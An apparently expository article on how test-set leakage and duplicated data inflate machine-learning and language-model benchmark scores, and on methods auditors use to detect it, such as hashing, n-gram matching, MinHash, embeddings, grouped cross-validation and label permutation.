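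The nearest-neighbour classifier in the benchmark took a vote among the five closest training rows, so one copy supplied only one of the five votes. Logistic regression fits all the rows with the same weights, one per input, so a single copy changes them very little. The three methods' gains from target encoding were much more similar, between 2.1 and 2.6 points, because that leak puts the label into a column that any of them can use.

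### The image-captioning audit

A captioning metric rates how well a caption describes an image. Some metrics are models trained on human ratings and tested on how well their scores agree with other human ratings. Zhang and colleagues audited three collections of ratings named Polaris, Nebula and Spica. They treated two images as identical if every decoded pixel matched, and two captions as identical if their text matched.

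The 68.4 per cent overlap mentioned earlier is the share of Polaris test samples that also occur in the Spica training set, where a sample is one person's rating of one caption for one image. The copies include the labels, and the average human rating is the same in both sets for 96.7 per cent of the duplicated image-caption pairs. The overlap is only 32 per cent when counted by pairs instead of ratings, because the duplicated captions are the ones that several people rated.

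The metric Pearl, trained on Spica, scored 61.3 on the Polaris test set. When Zhang and colleagues retrained it without any sample that also occurs in a test set, it scored 57.6. Both scores are 100 times Kendall's τ, which takes pairs of samples with different human ratings and compares how many the metric puts in the right order with how many it reverses.

Part of the 3.7-point drop may come from the smaller training set, because removing the duplicates also removed 13.7 per cent of the training samples. A model with less training data may do worse on everything. Pearl also lost 1.1 points on the Composite benchmark, which shares only one sample with the Spica training set.

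To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues used a difference-in-differences. They measured how much better Pearl did with the full training set than without the duplicates, once on the duplicated test samples and once on test samples whose images do not occur in the training set. The leak-specific gain is

I = (gain on duplicated samples) − (gain on samples with unseen images).

A general loss of quality lowers both groups and largely cancels out, whereas memorising particular samples helps only with those samples.

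They also trained a control model that kept the duplicates. For this model, they removed the same number of samples from the full training set, with similar ratings and numbers of raters, but chose samples that occur in no test set. The table shows the gains of the full-data model and the control over the model without duplicates, in points of τ.

| Polaris test samples | Full training set | Matched control |
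|---|---|---|
| Duplicated in training | +6.45 | +7.37 |
| Image not in training | +1.20 | +0.18 |
| Leak-specific gain (95% interval) | +5.24 (4.08 to 6.42) | +7.19 (6.09 to 8.31) |

The matched control had a larger gain on duplicated samples than the full training set did, and almost none on other samples, so the smaller training set can't explain the result. Its gain was probably larger because two of its three training runs continued for more epochs (passes through the training data).

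The gap on duplicated samples grew with every epoch, from 2.5 points after the first to 10.4 after the fifth. On all other Polaris samples, the versions stayed within half a point of each other. We would not expect a model that merely lacked useful data to fall further behind on exactly the samples that the other model trained on. The usual rule for choosing when to stop training offers little protection, because Pearl's validation score changed by at most half a point between epochs. The inflation in a single run therefore depends largely on when training happened to stop.

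DENEB, a metric trained on Nebula, gained much less, even though its training set contains half of the Polaris test samples with almost identical average ratings. Its leak-specific gain was 0.33 points, with an interval that includes zero, and its gap on duplicated samples did not exceed 0.9 points at any epoch.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The first is that Spica stores a caption once for each person who rated it, so Pearl trained on each duplicated pair 6.4 times per epoch on average, while Nebula stores each pair once. The second is that the models differ in how readily they memorise. To examine both, they trained simpler models on five overlapping parts of each collection and compared models that had trained on an image with one that hadn't. A three-layer network gained 8.4 points from the duplicates in Spica and 3.2 from those in Nebula. A linear model gained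 about 2 points from either, so the repetition seems to have mattered only for a model flexible enough to benefit from it.

Pearl came twelfth on the Polaris test set without the duplicates, but the leak would have put it first. The original papers aren't at fault, because each tested its own metric on data that hardly overlapped its training set. The problem arises when someone later compares metrics across the collections.

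### Repetition in language-model training

Contamination, the presence of test material in a language model's training data, also has a larger effect when the material is repeated. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch for *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* and inserted multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks into the training data different numbers of times. They held back 10,000 questions for comparison. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

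| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42 | 48 | 57 | 96 |
| 350 million | 45 | 56 | 70 | 96 |
| 1.6 billion | 52 | 68 | 82 | 95 |

Four copies in the training data added 6 points to the smallest model's score and 16 to the largest model's. These are values of a − c in the formula, so if only a tenth of a benchmark had four copies in the training data, the largest model's overall score would rise by about 1.6 points. With 144 copies, all three models came close to a perfect score, so model size made little difference.

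Leakage can affect scores differently on a test that requires written solutions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained models of up to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Scores stayed near the uncontaminated level with up to 10 copies and rose almost to the maximum at around 100. Models of similar size in Bordt and colleagues' experiment gained 11 points from four copies. The type of test probably explains much of this difference. To choose the right option, a model only has to give it a somewhat higher probability than the others, but to reproduce a solution it has to get a long sequence of tokens right.

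Schaeffer and colleagues' models assigned higher probability to the reference solutions after training on even one copy, so a model can retain leaked text even when its score doesn't change. The models retained only the exact text, so their scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, however many copies the training data contained.

Later training can weaken the effect. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions four times partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13 per cent of the remaining training, 87 per cent of that gain had disappeared. In a separate test on their smallest model, training on enough new text removed the effect of even 144 copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that the effect fades, although a statistically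 significant difference remained at 144 copies. The paper suggests that this is because the groups of questions differed in difficulty.

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers gave a model with seven billion parameters a final round of training that included three copies of six whole benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent after clean training on a similar number of examples. Clean training on a much larger set of 1.2 million examples gave 61.2 per cent, so a contaminated model can still score lower than a clean one that had better training.

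### Copied questions without their answers

The size of the effect also depends on whether the answer leaked along with the question. Translation makes this easy to test, because the source sentence and reference translation of each item can be leaked separately. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) removed the overlap they could find between their training and test data. They then added source sentences, reference translations, or matched pairs of the two from the test set to the training data of models with one and eight billion parameters.

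Training on test sentences paired with their translations raised the larger model's score by up to 30 BLEU points and the smaller one's by about 9. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference. Training on the source sentences alone, or the translations alone, had small and inconsistent effects. Good translation pairs might also have taught the models to translate better, so Kocyigit and colleagues tested the models on sentences from the following year's competition. Scores rose by up to 26 points more on the copied pairs than on the new sentences.

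Both the copied translation and its link to the source sentence matter here. The captioning collections are the more harmful case because the image, caption and rating stayed together. A copied label can also hurt if it contradicts the test label, as it did in the pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels.

### A corpus with many copies and little change

In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own detector of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to make a language model misbehave. Of the 5,000 records in their test corpus, 1,351 (27.0 per cent) were extra copies. Removing these changed no metric by a full point. Recall on the malicious records fell from 94.77 to 94.63 per cent, and the false-positive rate rose from 11.70 to 12.20 per cent.

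These copies were all inside the test corpus, so they couldn't help the detector memorise anything. They only gave the repeated texts more weight, which changes a score to the extent that the detector does better or worse on those texts than on the rest. The result doesn't show that 27 per cent overlap between training and test data would be harmless.

The same corpus had another overlap that could do more harm. The detector compares each input with a fixed set of reference examples, and 609 test records also occur in that set. Removing them raised recall slightly, to 94.94 per cent, but it also made the test easier, because most of them were plain texts and the detector did worse on these than on texts inside one of the corpus's fixed templates. The rise therefore does not show that the overlap gave no advantage.

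Among the plain malicious texts, recall was 92.4 per cent for the 303 that occur in the reference set and 83.2 per cent for the 642 that don't. The shared texts may be easier to recognise, so the nine-point gap isn't proof of leakage. If leakage caused the whole gap, it added about 28 detections among 3,479 malicious records, or 0.8 points of overall recall.

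## How do auditors find repeated inputs?

An auditor who has both the training and test data can find exact repeats with a short program. Reworded copies and records derived from a common original are harder to find, and every method for finding them misses some or raises false alarms. Auditors who can't see the training data need other tests.

### Exact matching, step by step

1. Fix the unit, meaning what counts as one input. It could be a question, a question with its answer, or an image with its caption.
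2. Normalise every unit by removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters or the compression of an image file.
3. Hash every normalised unit. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns content of any length into a short fingerprint. Identical content always gets the same fingerprint, and different content practically never does.
4. Look up each test fingerprint among the training fingerprints.
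5. Count the matches and state whether the count refers to stored rows or to distinct inputs.
6. Read a sample of the matched pairs to find false matches, and compare their labels.
7. Repeat this for every pair of splits and every source of training data, and report each result separately.

Suppose a training set contains the questions "Who wrote Emma?", "What is 3 + 5?" and "Name the capital of Peru." The table shows which of six test rows match one of these questions under each of three normalisations.

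| Test row | Unchanged | Lower case | Lower case, letters and digits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who wrote Emma?" | Match | Match | Match |
| "Who wrote Emma?" (stored again) | Match | Match | Match |
| "who wrote emma?" | – | Match | Match |
| "What is 3 − 5?" | – | – | Match |
| "What is the capital of Peru?" | – | – | – |
| "Who painted Guernica?" | – | – | – |
| Share of stored rows | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
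| Share of distinct questions | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Converting the inputs to lower case finds a real repeat that comparing the unchanged text misses. Deleting symbols creates a false match, because "3 + 5" and "3 − 5" become identical even though their answers are 8 and −2. Anyone who reads the matched pairs will notice this error. No normalisation in the table matches the two questions about Peru.

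The share of rows differs from the share of distinct questions because the test set stores the question about *Emma* several times. If a score averages over stored rows, the share of rows is the d in the inflation formula. The share of distinct inputs shows how much distinct material has leaked. The two figures differed in the same way in the captioning audit, where the share of ratings was more than twice the share of image-caption pairs.

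Auditors can miss a leak completely if they compare the wrong unit. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, audited ten benchmarks in which a classifier identifies the kind of malware from an image whose pixels are the program's bytes. In MalNet-Tiny, a benchmark of Android programs, no file hash occurred twice, because its creators had removed repeated files. Yet 14.9 per cent of the test images were pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image. Two Android apps may differ only in their signing certificate and version number, which changes the file's hash but not the code shown in the image. The classifier receives only the image, so the auditor has to hash the decoded pixels.

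The same audit shows that a removal rate understates duplication. Among the original programs in a benchmark called AndroDex, 35.7 per cent of the images have an identical copy, but keeping one image from each set of copies removes only 26.0 per cent. Comparing labels also showed that 17,317 images in MaleX belong to sets of identical images that include both malware and harmless programs, so no classifier can get them all right.

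The last step, checking every source, is easy to skip. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a check that found no overlap in mathematics or common-sense questions. Its build script had left out the logic questions because the developers assumed that the source of those questions was used only for evaluation. The training data came from the same source, and 175 of the 450 logic questions shared a run of 13 tokens with it. Removing those 175 questions changed the scores of individual model versions by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points.

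### Shared word sequences

Benchmark questions in training data are usually part of a longer document, such as a web page or an exercise sheet, so the hash of the document doesn't match the hash of the question. Auditors therefore look for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that appear in both.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes a recent version of n-gram matching. The developers split each benchmark item into question, answer and passage, and stored hashes of all its 8-grams in an index. They searched every training document for matches. Rare 8-grams counted for more than common ones, and short items had to match more closely than long ones. The developers reviewed the results for each benchmark and dataset before removing anything. They state that the method doesn't find paraphrased or translated items.

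The highest contamination rate found was 0.026 per cent of training documents. Because this rate is a share of the training data, it is a poor measure of how much of a benchmark has leaked. In a million documents, a rate of 0.026 per cent is 260 documents, which could contain all 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond.

Auditors can now search even very large collections for exact strings. Xu, Liu and Choi (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of internet text in 50 days on one machine, so that anyone can check whether and where a string occurs in it. They used the index to measure contamination in many benchmarks and published the rates.

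The kinds of errors an auditor makes depend on n. A 20-word question contains eight 13-grams, all of which include the tenth word, so a 13-gram check misses a copy in which only that word has been changed. The same question contains thirteen 8-grams, five of which don't include the tenth word, so an 8-gram check still finds the copy.

Searching for shorter n-grams finds more altered copies but also more coincidental matches. In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, Lorup (2026) studied a language model that plays two roles, a proposer and a verifier, each with private notes. A mask prevented the verifier from reading the proposer's notes. Lorup looked for 4-grams that appeared in both those notes and the verifier's text. This check gave a figure of 84 per cent leakage, but when Lorup read the matches, most were legitimate, because the two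 roles had solved the same problem and written the same equations and facts.

Lorup then ignored 4-grams that occurred in the problem or in the proposer's public statements. The check then gave 54 per cent with the mask and 64 per cent without it. Only the ten-point difference could reflect access to the notes, and a reader who saw only the 54 per cent would still have concluded that the mask had failed. Stock phrases such as "which of the following statements is true" cause the same problem in benchmark audits. Running the check on material that can't contain the test, such as documents older than the benchmark, shows how many matches are coincidental.

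A match on the question alone also means less than a match on question and answer. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) generally doesn't count test inputs without answers as contamination. It also lists ways a leaked item can change before it reaches the training data: it can lose its wrong answer options, gain extra context, have its answer reworded, or have its answer placed before the question. Indexing questions and answers separately, as in *K2-Horizon*, lets an auditor report which part matched.

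### Jaccard similarity and MinHash

For texts of similar length, auditors often measure how much two sets of n-grams have in common. The Jaccard similarity of sets A and B is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

"What is the capital of Peru" contains five pairs of neighbouring words and "Name the capital of Peru" contains four. They share three pairs ("the capital", "capital of" and "of Peru") and contain six distinct pairs in total, so their Jaccard similarity is J = 3/6 = 0.5.

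Jaccard similarity is unsuitable for finding a short question in a long document. A 20-word question has 16 runs of five words, and a 1,000-word page that quotes it in full has 996. Their similarity is about 16/996, or 0.016, although the page contains the whole question. Containment, the share of the question's n-grams that occur in the page, would be 1.

Comparing every pair of documents takes too long. In *CS246*, a Stanford course on mining large datasets, Leskovec (2025) calculates that a million documents form about 500 billion pairs, which would take five days to check at a million comparisons per second. Ten million documents would take more than a year.

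MinHash makes comparing documents faster by replacing each one with a small signature. A hash function assigns a number to every n-gram, in effect at random, and the program keeps the smallest number in each document. If A and B are the sets of n-grams in two documents, each n-gram in A ∪ B is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the documents have the same minimum only if that n-gram is in both sets. The probability of this is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the Jaccard similarity. With 100 hash functions, each document gets a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of positions in which two signatures agree estimates the Jaccard similarity.

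Banding then avoids comparing all the signatures. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and compares two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one band. If their similarity is s, they agree on a whole band with probability sʳ. They fail to agree on any of the b bands with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so the probability that the program compares them is

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

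With 20 bands of five numbers and a similarity of 0.8, the probability that a given band matches is 0.8⁵ = 0.328. The probability that none of the 20 bands matches is 0.672²⁰ = 0.00035, so the program misses about one such pair in 3,000. The table gives the probability that a pair is compared with this arrangement and with ten bands of ten numbers.

| Similarity s | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 |
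|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 0.006% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 5.9% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 24.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 67.9% |

Longer bands avoid unnecessary comparisons but miss about a third of the pairs with a similarity of 0.8. With 20 bands, nearly half of the pairs with a similarity of 0.5 also pass, so the auditor should calculate the real similarity of every pair that passes. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) first screened 83 software-engineering benchmarks with MinHash, and people then labelled the matches.

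### Matching by meaning, and choosing a threshold

The questions about Peru have the same content in different words. To find such semantic duplicates, auditors use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v treated as vectors:

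cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Auditors can represent each text as a vector, called an embedding, and compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if both vectors point in the same direction. The auditor retrieves the training texts most similar to each test item and then has to decide how similar a text must be to count as a repeat.

Many teams look for pairs whose embedding similarity falls within a fixed range. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a check for exact matches, then one for shared 8-grams, and finally an embedding search that keeps pairs with a cosine between 0.75 and 0.95. The search leaves out pairs above 0.95 on the grounds that exact matching has already found them. But it could miss near-copies of very short questions, since a seven-word question with one word changed has no exact match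 and is too short to contain an 8-gram.

Reporting each test item's highest similarity lets readers apply their own threshold. *GLAN-QnA-KR* (2026), which describes a set of Korean training questions, does this for seven benchmarks. The highest Jaccard similarity for any test question was 0.163, far below the threshold of 0.8. A separate pass used embeddings to look for paraphrases. But the audit compared the test questions with only a random sample of 20,000 of the 303,000 training questions. If the full set contained a single copy of a test question, the audit had a 93 per cent chance of missing it.

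A similarity threshold is more convincing if it has been tested against independent evidence. Larson and Leach gave each malware image a 64-bit fingerprint that changes little when the image changes little, and treated two images as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed by at most four bits. On five of seven benchmarks, at most 0.15 per cent of these pairs had different labels, compared with 50 to 99 per cent of random pairs. For one benchmark, they also compared the program files behind the images. On a scale where 0 means almost identical, the median distance between files was at most 4 for matched images and 280 for other pairs from the same malware family. They also varied the threshold. In the MaleVis benchmark, 38.3 per cent of test images had a match in training when all 64 bits had to agree, and 50.6 per cent did when four could differ, so the leak was serious even at the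 strictest setting.

### Records that descend from the same original

Evidence of a shared origin can come from sources other than text similarity. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) used 262,276 Reddit posts about four conditions. Of these, 149,195 were originals. Someone had made the rest from the originals by replacing words with synonyms and deleting words at random, to enlarge the smaller classes.

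A random split put 26,228 records in the test set. MinHash, using runs of five words and a similarity threshold of 0.8, flagged 7,622 of them (29.1 per cent) as near-duplicates of training records. Removing these would have left 18,606 records, of which 5,588 (30.0 per cent) still had a related record in the training data. Some were altered versions of a training post or of a post with another version in training, and others were originals with an altered version in training.

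In total, 13,164 test records had such a relative. MinHash found 7,576 of them (58 per cent) and wrongly flagged only 46 other records. It missed the other 5,588 related records because changing one word alters five runs of five words. If three widely spaced words are replaced in a 50-word post, 15 of its 46 runs change. The two versions then share 31 of 61 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.51, which is well below the threshold.

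The share of test records with a relative in training also varies widely between classes. All 3,500 test records on schizophrenia had a relative in training, because the class had grown from 500 originals to 35,000 records. None of the 12,728 test records on suicidal thoughts had a relative in training, because that class had no altered records.

The data showed which records were altered but not which originals they came from. Boulila and colleagues matched each altered record to the most similar original in its class, using a measure of word overlap that gives common words less weight. The median similarity was above 0.98 in every class, so the typical altered record had a very close original. If several originals were almost identical, the method may have picked the wrong one. Teams can avoid this uncertainty by storing the original's identifier with each altered record.

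After the auditors put all versions of each post on the same side of the split, MinHash flagged 0.37 per cent of the new test set and an embedding search flagged 0.78 per cent. Removing everything that either method flagged changed the main score only from 0.8436 to 0.8440. They couldn't check whether the same people had written posts in both sets, because the files no longer contained the authors' names.

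### The Olmo 3 study

The developers of the language model Olmo 3 publish its training data, so outsiders can search it for benchmark questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the data for questions from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python tasks), CodeForces (competition programming problems), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and MuSR (long stories that require reasoning, such as murder mysteries).

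*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a decontamination tool that searches for benchmark n-grams. Auditors still found exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the ZebraLogic test set in the model's data for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The developers probably missed the copies because they had concentrated on data for an earlier stage. They have since corrected the problem.

To look for semantic duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues computed embeddings for all the data from the later training stages and a random 1 per cent of the data from the earlier ones, about 260 gigabytes. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, they took up to 100 of the closest texts from each of five datasets and asked a language model whether each was a duplicate. A text counted if it posed the same task or a more general one, or if it supplied the key idea for a solution. A second, stronger model checked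 the texts that the first had labelled duplicates.

By this standard, 100 per cent of MBPP problems and 76 per cent of CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate (an earlier version of the paper gave 78 per cent for CodeForces). High cosine similarity was not enough to identify a duplicate, since only 60 to 85 per cent of pairs above 0.8 were duplicates. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4 per cent of CodeForces problems, so the share of problems found to have duplicates depends on how many candidates the auditor examines.

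The share of problems with at least one match also depends on the judge's errors. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they examined a limited number of candidates and the judge missed 30.4 per cent of the CodeForces pairs in which the training text posed a more general task. But in a manual check of 190 pairs, the judge also accepted up to 5.5 per cent of the pairs that weren't duplicates. At that rate, a problem with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would have a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one false match. The rate may be much lower for typical candidates, because the 190 pairs weren't a simple random sample. Still, the share is very sensitive to false positives, so I would not treat 76 per cent as a lower bound.

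There is stronger evidence that ordinary decontamination misses these duplicates, because Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published procedures and applied them to the duplicate pairs they had found.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Full procedure for Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
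| Full procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8, with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Developers have missed paraphrases in practice too. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that paraphrased questions from the science benchmark GPQA entered the training data. The developers meant to paraphrase only the training parts of 25 benchmarks, but selected those parts by name. They tracked the benchmark scores during training but didn't notice the leak, because the scores rose slowly, as they would with real progress.

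### What semantic duplicates do to scores

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves. The table shows the change in accuracy from before this training, in percentage points. The ranges cover several ways of making the duplicates.

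| Benchmark | Copies used in training | Half with copies in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | +22 | +21 |
| MuSR | Semantic | +20 to +22 | +20 to +22 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | +11.5 | +6.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic | −9 to +2 | −9 to 0 |
| MBPP | Exact | +17 | +2 |
| MBPP | Semantic | +9 | +7 |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on stories that were not in its training data, so memorising individual answers can't explain the gain. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", meaning improvement that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of mystery stories, stayed at about 28 per cent.

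The evidence for calling the effect "shallow" is mixed. Olmo 3 already scored close to chance on TrueDetective, which may be too hard for it to show any improvement. On HumanEval, the benchmark related to MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy from 55 to 67 per cent, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. The MBPP results are also noisy. According to the earlier version of the paper, the original model scored six points higher on one half of the benchmark than on the other, a gap almost as large as the seven-point gain from training.

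Spiesberger and colleagues also trained the model on the texts closest to MuSR in the existing training data, and accuracy barely changed. They conclude that similarity of topic isn't enough to raise it. This comparison is weak for MuSR because the training data contained nothing like a MuSR story, and the highest cosine similarity was about 0.4. New stories from the program that generated the benchmark would be a better control. If they helped as much as the duplicates, the model would have learned how to solve this kind of puzzle. That gain would be legitimate evidence of skill at such puzzles, but misleading as evidence of reasoning in general.

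A further experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. For a typical MBPP problem, about four in 10,000 training texts were semantic duplicates, so the researchers trained models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each story in one half of MuSR. For Olmo 3 and two Qwen models, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. The earlier version found a smaller gain for Olmo 3 and none for Qwen3, so the size of the effect seems to depend on details of the training. The proportion also comes from an unusually easy benchmark. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, which many programmers have written a function to do, and harder problems have fewer duplicates.

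### Random against grouped cross-validation

An auditor can look for a leak without matching any texts by running cross-validation twice on the same data, once with rows assigned to folds at random and once with all rows from the same person, document or recording in the same fold. If the random version scores much higher, the model is probably benefiting from related rows in the training data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, lists this gap as a symptom of group leakage. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, call the gap "a cheap leakage meter".

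The gap is large when the model can recognise the group and the group reveals the label. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which a classifier identifies drones from segments of radio recordings. Each recording has only one label, so a model that recognises the recording can predict the label from it. Its error in random cross-validation can therefore be close to zero, even if it would do badly on a new recording.

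Hai and Li measured a gap of at most 0.011 in AUROC for classifiers that use a language model's activations to predict which demographic group a sentence refers to. They put the same set of contexts around every kind of sentence, so recognising a context didn't help. When every sentence named a group, the gap was below 0.0001, but AUROC was already about 1.0, which left no room for a gap. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* also found a gap of only 0.01 when predicting clicks on advertisements, with the data grouped by advertisement. It suggests that medical data grouped by patient would show larger gaps, but no such data was available for the study.

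The split can also change which model looks best. In *Refnd* (2026), a small neural network's predictions on sequence data correlated with the true values at 0.664 under a random split, 0.065 higher than a linear model's. When the split kept similar sequences together, the correlation fell to 0.575 and the lead to 0.022. Under the paper's own, stricter split, the linear model did slightly better.

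A gap doesn't measure leakage precisely, because the two procedures may differ in other ways. *bioLeak* (2026) compared a leaking analysis with a guarded one and attributed only 47 per cent of the difference in AUROC to the leaked features. The rest came from other choices, such as how the analysis selected features and split the data. A small gap doesn't prove that the split is clean, because related rows can have different group labels. The same paper found near-identical samples in separate medical studies, so they could end up in both the training and test data even when each study was kept whole. If related rows have opposite labels, as in Yen's pairs of passages, the random split gives the lower score. An auditor should therefore investigate a large gap in either direction.

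## How do auditors find out whether a probe had the answer?

An auditor can find repeated inputs from the data alone, but usually has to run a probe's code to find out whether the true answer reached the probe, because the answer can enter at any step between the raw test item and the reported score. The most direct test is to change the answers and see what else changes.

### Changing the labels and running everything again

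The auditor starts by tracing every value the probe uses back to its origin. This covers the text, the position at which the probe reads, the constants that scale the activations, the layer and the threshold. None of them should depend on the test labels. People make mistakes when they read code, so the auditor then checks by experiment:

```
run(test_labels):
    restore the same random state
    inputs      = build_inputs(raw_test_items, test_labels)
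    settings    = choose_settings(training_data, inputs, test_labels)
    predictions = predict(inputs, settings)
    return inputs, settings, predictions

first = run(true_labels)
if run(true_labels) differs from first:
    measure this variation before going on

repeat 20 times:
    changed = run(random_reassignment(true_labels))
    report everything in changed that differs from first
```

In a clean procedure, changing the test labels affects nothing before scoring, because no earlier step uses them. If the reading position moves, a script is searching for the recorded answer, as in exact-answer reading. If the chosen layer changes, somebody selected it by its test score. A cruder check hides the labels, so that any step that needs them stops with an error.

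Auditors should reassign the labels at random, not just reverse them. According to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), researchers usually score probes for evaluation awareness by the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers. Reversing every label turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, which is just as far from 0.5, so the same layer is chosen and the test doesn't detect that the labels were used to choose it. After a random reassignment, a different layer will usually be chosen.

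Auditors do the second run with the true labels because some programs give different results each time. When Grynets and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove chance from the replies, its verdicts still disagreed on 6 of 247 records. Comparing the requests sent to a model is therefore safer than comparing its replies. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) describes a subtler problem in a benchmark that tests each model periodically during training. Testing and training use the same random-number generators, so how often a model is tested can change the rest of its training even though no label is involved. Separating the two changed average scores by 0.28 to 0.46 points, about as much as changing the random seed.

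Grynets and colleagues also used canaries, unique marker strings that they placed in every field the model was not supposed to receive. Their test fails if a marker appears in a request, a log or an output. Canaries can catch leaks that the label test misses. The original record identifiers named the defect, and rewriting the label column would not have changed them, but a marker in the identifier field would have appeared in the requests.

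The label test has a counterpart in computer security called non-interference, which requires two runs that differ only in secret data to produce the same public output. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) applies this idea to simulated trading, where the secret data are future prices and reports. A detector that compared two runs missed 18 of 33 planted leaks. A program that analysed the code without running it missed none, but it also rejected some clean code. Fonseca designed the leaks to be difficult, so the detector's failure rate is not typical. The result still shows that two matching runs are weak evidence of a clean procedure, since a leak may affect only cases where the secret data weren't changed.

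If the inputs already contain the answer, as with the hypertension drugs, changing the recorded label can't reveal the leak. Auditors have to change or remove parts of the input instead.

### Baselines that see only part of the input

A restricted-input baseline is a model that receives only information that shouldn't be enough to do the task. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes training a new model on one part of the input and testing it on the same part of the test items. For example, a model can answer many questions about pictures without seeing the pictures. With a language model, the auditor can change the prompt instead of training a new model. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gives models the options of a multiple-choice question without the question and compares their accuracy with that of always choosing the most frequent letter. A much higher accuracy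 suggests that the options give the answer away, though a capable model might also work out what the question was.

An auditor can test as little as a single column. Galal (2026), in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, tested columns of Edge-IIoTset, a standard dataset for detecting attacks on networks of industrial devices, on which published accuracies exceed 99 per cent. The dataset comes with instructions to treat seven columns as categories. Many of their entries are zeros, which mean that a network message didn't use a particular protocol. The dataset's creators processed normal traffic and attacks separately, and in four of the seven columns the zero became "0" in normal traffic and "0.0" in attacks. When the columns are treated as categories, these count as different values and reveal the class.

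Galal used three measures. The first, the separation rate, is the share of rows whose entry occurs in only one class. The second is the accuracy of a decision tree given only one column and tested on held-out rows. The third, normalised mutual information, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the entries and the classes correspond. The table shows four of the seven columns.

| Column | Separation rate | Accuracy from this column alone | Normalised mutual information |
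|---|---|---|---|
| Length of DNS query name | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| MQTT topic | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| HTTP request version | 0.396 | 0.846 | 0.138 |
| HTTP referer | 0.195 | 0.846 | 0.078 |

The HTTP columns show why one measure isn't enough. In the HTTP request version, 62,472 of the 133,499 attack rows have an entry that never occurs in normal traffic, and ranking those rows first would give an AUROC of about 0.73. By accuracy alone, this version looks useless, because attacks make up 84.6 per cent of the rows and a tree that always answers "attack" also has an accuracy of 0.846.

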